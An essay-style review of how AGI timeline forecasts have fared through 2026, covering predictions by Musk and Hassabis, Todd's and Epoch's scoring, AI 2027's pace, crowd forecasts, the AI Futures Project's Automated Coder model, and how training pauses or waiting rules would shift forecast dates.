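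In 2024, Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence "may happen this year" and otherwise "next year for sure". His likeliest date had slipped by up to a year, about a year after the first forecast. His latest date was still the end of 2026, because in 2024 he had also said "within two years". The claim also became harder to meet, because "probably" turned into "for sure" and the AI now had to be smarter than any human "at anything". In 2025 the best models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none solved the hardest problem. If Musk says "next year" again after 2026, his forecast will have slipped by about a year for each year that passed, by any measure.

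Hassabis passes the test, though his forecast moved later before moving earlier again. The middle of his predicted window was about 2029 in early 2025, between 2033 and 2034 in January 2026, and the spring of 2029 by October. The January figure may overstate the change. Hindustan Times reports that he also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, before his window of five to ten years began. If 2030 was his real central estimate, his forecast has moved by only about a year in either direction since early 2025.

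Across the whole field, predicted dates for human-level AI once kept moving later. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. A date about 20 years away is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives.

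In 2010, Hassabis and Shane Legg estimated that AGI was about twenty years away. That fit this pattern exactly, so the estimate deserved little weight at the time. But someone who said "twenty years" in 1970 and was still saying it in 1990 had learned nothing about the date, whereas Hassabis's estimate has stayed near 2030 for 16 years. The old joke that AGI is always twenty years away no longer applies to him, though his estimate could still be wrong.

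### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In the most detailed recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) examined forecasts made since early 2025, including his own, and concluded that almost all the forecasters had expected too little progress. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a three-year survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events.

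| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above every group's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
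| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most people: no | None so far |

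Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code roughly fits, if he meant code at Anthropic and if "more than 80%" is close enough. Applying the same rule to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range from October 2028 to October 2035. This is a big extrapolation from much shorter predictions, but it shows that a forecast could be "slightly too optimistic" in this sense and still be wrong by years.

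Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low.

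Todd published the review in October, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December, which biases the review towards finding underestimates. A forecast of 32% is clearly too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but nobody can call a forecast too high until its deadline has passed. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, now looks too high, but it doesn't yet count as a miss. The timing can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes the overall verdict more lopsided than it would be in January.

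The questions are also closely related. Three of them concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, so being wrong about all three is more like one large mistake than three separate ones.

### Why other reviews reach different verdicts

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them answering around the start of 2025, forecast where AI would be by the end of that year. They did well on most benchmarks but had mixed results on risks and real-world effects. They correctly expected OpenAI to raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, but gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which it did. They also misjudged revenue and public concern.

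| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
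| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, forecasting in August 2025, expected a lower score even for the end of 2026, and most people on his panel expected one lower still. So the two reviews disagree at least partly because the organisers asked different people. Epoch's forecasters came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which follows AI progress closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They probably expected faster AI progress than almost any other group of that size, but they still underestimated revenue by half.

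The experts on the LEAP panel were much more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that the vast majority of their median forecasts for 2030 fall far short of what laboratory leaders have warned of. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If that chance was the same every year, it was about 6% in the first year. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, within about a year of the forecast.

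The 18% will be harder to score because the Forecasting Research Institute has described it both as a ninefold rise and as roughly a fourfold one, which implies starting points of about 2% and 4.5%. Survey wording has also caused trouble. The institute misdescribed a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgements, and corrected its account in *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal pointed out the error.

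Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind METR's analysis of pretraining loss, tried to forecast specific tasks rather than benchmark scores. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She scored them in August in "Hurtling through 2026" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel. It had also proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not written them up well enough.

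That makes about four out of ten by mid-August, compared with the five that Cotra's probabilities implied by December. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Some were still missing. She could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 was "very clearly far" from happening. She acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

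Although Cotra placed third in the survey that Epoch reviewed, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about 2025's benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual belief that AI's test scores improve faster than its economic value.

AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the most prominent public predictions, reports the worst record. By September 2026 it had resolved five of its 11 predictions and marked only one as correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 72%, so the 20% figure means little. Prominent predictions also tend to be extreme. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates and warned of the same selection effect. A collection of confident claims about what AI would never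 do would look quite different. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, recalls a long record of such claims that AI later proved wrong.

How predictions are marked matters as much as which ones are selected. Under the ledger's rules, a prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd would call the late one slightly too optimistic. The rules can also test a different claim from the one that was made. Hinton forecast how well AI would read scans, but the ledger's verdict depends on whether the number of radiologists fell. That is a different prediction, though he may well have missed on both counts.

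### Keeping pace with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, measures how fast events are unfolding relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. A yes-or-no grade would lose information because the scenario describes a whole course of events.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as its AI 2027 scenario predicted, though results varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The speed-up of AI research was also behind the scenario, mainly because the team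 had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

By August the project's estimate of progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the expected speed, which Todd considers one of the most accurate records of any forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the expected speed, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70% to 90%, it would start between March and October 2027 and end between about May 2028 and March 2029.

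The project expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, which moved the earlier range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It also cautions that the pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, and weighting all 15 equally would have given 75% rather than 65%. For METR's time horizon, the pace is 104% when measured against the trajectory the team's model implied, but 66% against the trajectory the team published, which contained an error.

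The team should also have expected events to run a little behind the scenario. It showed the single most likely course of events, which Todd points out comes earlier than a median forecast. In April 2025 the team's median forecast for an AI that could outdo the best human engineers at coding was roughly 2028, but in the scenario it arrives in early 2027.

The *AI 2027* predictions graded so far all come from the uneventful early part of its scenario. Its distinctive claim is that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year, and nobody can grade that until coding has been automated. A sceptic who expected rapid progress followed by a long plateau would have scored just as well up to now.

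### Does a good record carry over to AGI?

In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on benchmarks in 2025 therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one group's date for AGI.

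Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about what benchmark gains mean rather than how fast they will come. The useful questions are therefore those on which the two camps expect different answers.

Converting the errors into time also helps, since the dispute is about a date. Forecasters expected $16 billion of revenue and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, but revenue was growing about 4.8-fold a year, so they were only five months out. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties in 2030, so he was more than three years out. The AI researchers were out by 28 years on mathematics. Amodei's forecast on code erred in the other direction and was at least eight months too early. On Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take "a year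 or two". That margin would be very good for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is at least as long as the whole of Hassabis's October window.

Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress on narrow questions whose answers a computer could check. Broader predictions, that AI would be smarter than any person, join the workforce or take over a profession, came true late or haven't yet come true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon be doing world-class mathematics, and Gary Marcus wrongly called this "pure fantasy". But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

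Hassabis's definition of AGI makes his prediction very broad, so the leaders' record on broad claims seems the better guide. That record suggests AGI will arrive later than he predicts. But the sample is tiny, and most of it comes from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Hassabis was the most cautious of the four for years, so the others' misses are weak evidence about his accuracy, and he has made few short-term predictions of his own to judge.

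More broad predictions will soon reach their deadlines. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028, seven months before Hassabis's window opens. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by October 2029, and think the automated researcher is 60% likely to arrive on time if AGI meets that date and 15% likely if it doesn't. The researcher's arrival on time would then raise her estimate for AGI to 63%, and its absence would cut it to 17%. For this test to work, OpenAI would have to publish its criteria for success well before March 2028 and let someone else judge whether the system meets them.

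## How forecasters now estimate the arrival of AGI

Most company leaders give a date for AGI without a method others could repeat. Other forecasters survey experts, pool the estimates of a crowd, or build a model of AI progress. Their central dates vary from 2027 to 2116, largely because they ask about different events.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question was worded. In autumn 2023 they wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while others gave the probability that it would be reached within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the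 curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

In the previous round, in 2022, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060. Within about a year, that date moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds. Both rounds used the same two question framings, so framing is unlikely to have caused the change, though Sarma and colleagues note that it can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The researchers had probably been slow to take earlier progress into account.

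The researchers answered in 2023, before there were reasoning models or useful coding agents, although the journal article appeared only in October 2025. Their median of 2047 also doesn't show how much probability they put on early dates. They collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Their definition includes physical tasks, which Hassabis's latest definition seems to leave out, so their forecast is compatible with more than a 10% chance that he is right.

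Newer panels ask about narrower events in the nearer future. The LEAP panel asks experts about benchmarks, revenue and working hours. A pilot study published in August 2025 (METR, 2025) asked forecasters about the effects of AI automating AI research. Some economic models imply that such automation would compress many years of progress into months, while sceptics expect a much smaller effect. Panels like these can check their members' forecasts within a year or two, but Grace and colleagues cannot check a date in 2047 that soon.

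### What the crowd is forecasting

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a single estimate. It has two long-running questions about AGI, each requiring a single system to meet four criteria.

| Metaculus question | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Pass a basic text Turing test; score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages; explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
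| "General" AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it; assemble a complicated model car from its instructions; average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

Neither question tests whether AI can do a job. A system could satisfy the first without remembering anything from the previous day, so an early date for "weakly general" AI is little evidence about Hassabis's forecast. The second is easier to meet than his definition in one way, because it requires no scientific originality, but harder in another, because a machine that matched every human mental ability would still fail if nobody had built robot hands good enough to assemble the car.

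Forecasters' dates on questions of this kind fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report that this includes questions with a robotics requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a combined estimate of 2030, as of December 2025, from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market. The underlying questions have different criteria, so 2030 is not a forecast for any single event.

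Crowd forecasts have the advantage of changing daily, whereas Grace and colleagues' results stay fixed until the next round. But forecasters can earn money or points by exploiting a question's exact wording. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains about this and about how few questions the markets cover. The wording problem is worse than usual for AGI, because a forecaster who thinks real AGI is ten years away should still give an early date if the written criteria are easy to meet.

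### The August 2026 model

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model represents progress as growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. The model then simulates growth to that level, including AI's contribution to its own development, to estimate when the milestone will arrive.

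Until this summer, the project used METR's time horizons to set the required level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, described two problems with relying on them alone. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the horizon's doubling time will keep shrinking, and small differences in this assumption lead to very different dates.

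The three forecasters added two other ways to set the capability level for an Automated Coder. One uses coding uplift at AI companies, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Revenue is easy to observe, but forecasters still have to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and that amount depends partly on prices and profit margins. The three give uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearer. If AI makes engineers 20 or 30 times as fast, the engineers are contributing very little that the company needs.

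*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it striking that all three approaches gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is only modestly reassuring, because he chose the inputs for each approach and already had a date in mind. He and his colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

### Working out the date by hand

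A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. This version needs only three inputs. In August, Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder.

Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

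The table shows results for different inputs. The 1.2x comes from the top of the range in METR's later developer trial, a range that METR considers too low. The 32x is the full model's median requirement. The row with 4x and 3.5 months uses Anthropic's April staff survey and allows for Mythos Preview having been ahead of the company's trend. The eight-month doubling time is only an illustration.

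| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 6.57 | January 2031 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.66 | May 2027 |

The date differs by more than three and a half years between the last two rows. The required uplift matters least, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait proportionally. The doubling time is also hard to measure, and the estimate comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25x and then, seven months later, at 4x. If staff became more enthusiastic as the models improved, the estimated doubling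 time would be too short.

Forecasters can also use the formula to check those surveys. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12x in informal polls. With a five-month doubling time, going from 12x to 20x takes four months, so Anthropic would have an Automated Coder in February 2027. If the company still wants to hire software engineers in spring 2027, the polls most likely overstated the uplift.

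In the full model, uplift accelerates as AI automates more of the work. The forecasters then adjust the model's output for factors they think it omits. Their August medians for the arrival of an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo put an 80% chance on its arrival between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's range was wide partly because an earlier model had produced a date he now thinks was too early, and he expected this one to have undiscovered faults too.

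### An Automated Coder is not AGI

Coding is only one stage of AI research, so an Automated Coder could still be very bad at deciding which experiment to run next. It could also be very bad at law or at managing people.

The AI Futures Project therefore also forecasts two later milestones. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the three milestones, TED-AI is the closest to what Hassabis means by AGI. It is stricter than his definition because it compares AI with top experts, but it also allows a few exceptions, which his does not.

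| Method | Event | Who answered, and when | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Survey | All occupations can be fully automated | The same survey | 2116 |
| Crowd | AGI, on mixed criteria | Metaculus and Manifold users, December 2025 | 2030 |
| Model and judgement | Automated Coder | Three AI Futures Project forecasters, August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
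| Model and judgement | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project forecasters, November 2026 | 2027 |
| Model and judgement | TED-AI | The same forecasters | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's date of November 2027 is for a much narrower achievement than the crowd's 2030, so the gap between them doesn't show that he was two years more optimistic in August. The November forecast for TED-AI is a better comparison with Hassabis's forecast, and it is earlier. These forecasters think AI may well match top experts at nearly everything before his window begins.

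### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland keep changing their dates

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when he and Lifland began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that this median had moved later by the time they published in April 2025. They kept the scenario's dates partly because moving everything by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. All the authors still thought 2027 was among the most likely years.

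A new model published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could automate all coding. This revision came mainly from a change in modelling, whereas the later revisions were more a response to events.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
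|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before full automation of coding |
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster, better coding agents |
| Automated Coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

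The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised measurements and the results of new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that second change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. It is less convincing than the first because it is based on his impression of one model rather than a measurement.

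The forecasters also gave some weight to commercial success, such as Anthropic's coding tool reaching annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They noted, as weak evidence, that some researchers they respect at AI companies were standing by even earlier dates.

November's revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these estimates that the use of AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

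They extrapolated from the new figures in several ways. The simplest assumes that AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, keeps improving at the recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027.

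The agreement between these results is less impressive than it looks because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that smaller gain, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, leaving much less for the August model to explain. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, though this is only a partial objection because one company is enough to build a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues were also relying on a corrected version of their model without having determined why the original was wrong.

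Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He thinks people should have made much of this revision months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He has a point, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier three times in a row. But in 2025 they had moved their dates later, so a similar run of disappointing evidence would presumably lead them to do so again.

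### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a video essay on 13 November, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", according to Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports that he also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the shorter forecast was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

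Two weeks later, Patel published a debate called *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In it, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. That would be at least as dramatic as Hassabis's AGI and would happen by early in Hassabis's window.

Some of the gap between 2030 and 2040 exists because the forecasters are dating different events. Patel's date is for AI that could match experts, and full automation may also require robots, factories and time to install them. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, separates the two stages in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually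 be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. He could agree with Patel that AGI may be very close and with Erdil that automating the economy will take until the 2040s.

The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about research. Patel thinks AI that can do AI research will make progress much faster. Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that research also needs computing power for experiments, so a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before would soon have more ideas than it could test. He expects AI to become economically important mainly by taking over ordinary work across the economy. Alexander considers this question one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody has observed research with far more talent than computing power. He thinks progress under those conditions might fizzle out or become explosive.

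Their positions lead to different expectations for the end of 2028.

| What to look at | What Patel's view implies | What Erdil's median implies |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff at leading AI companies | AI chooses research directions as well as the best people do | Companies still compete for top researchers because AI cannot replace them |
| Progress from a fixed number of chips | Several times as fast as in 2025 | Somewhat faster, with experiments waiting for chips |
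| Ordinary office work | May lag behind AI research | AI does a growing share, but many tasks still need people |

The second row would be the most informative because it tests the mechanism they disagree about. New records in mathematics would be much less informative, since Erdil can expect many more of them without changing his forecast date.

An undecided reader can work out in advance how much to change her mind. If she starts by giving Patel's and Erdil's views a 50% chance each of being right, she then needs the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 under each view. Erdil put it at 20%. Patel gave no probability, so she assumes 65% for his view. Her confidence in Patel's view should then fall to about 30% if there is no explosion by 2029 and rise to 76% if there is one.

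### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It explicitly adopted this condition only in August 2026. Until then, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Grace and colleagues similarly told their survey respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.

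A forecast made on the condition that nobody slows down AI development overstates the chance that the event will happen if it is quoted without that condition. Suppose the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the project's range, if nobody slows down. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out TED-AI by then should estimate the overall chance at 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

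OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training runs. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

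These measures would add very different amounts of time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the project's model to estimate the median delay from each.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

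In the forecasting model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the model they start training in January can include six more weeks of improvements. Waiting periods cause longer postponements because, with every new model, they interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

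Anthropic's delay alone would therefore hardly excuse a missed forecast, but a longer waiting period could. Suppose AI is on course to meet Hassabis's definition in July 2029, well within his window, and the United States then adopts the 60- to 90-day rule. A five-month delay would move the date to December 2029, and Hassabis would miss his deadline even though he had judged the technology correctly. An international agreement could add years to the delay, and Lifland thinks many years are needed to make the risks very small.

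Competition makes long delays by a single company unlikely. 80,000 Hours points out that each week of waiting lets rivals release better models and win customers, and that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Forecasters therefore have to predict politics as well as technology. AI forecasting systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they may not help much with this yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a particular law passed.

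Forecasters could use estimates like Lifland's to keep slowdowns from excusing every missed prediction, by stating beforehand how much extra time each kind of delay would justify. By his estimates, a six-week training delay would justify extending a forecast for AGI by about three days, and a 90-day waiting rule would justify extending it by about five months.
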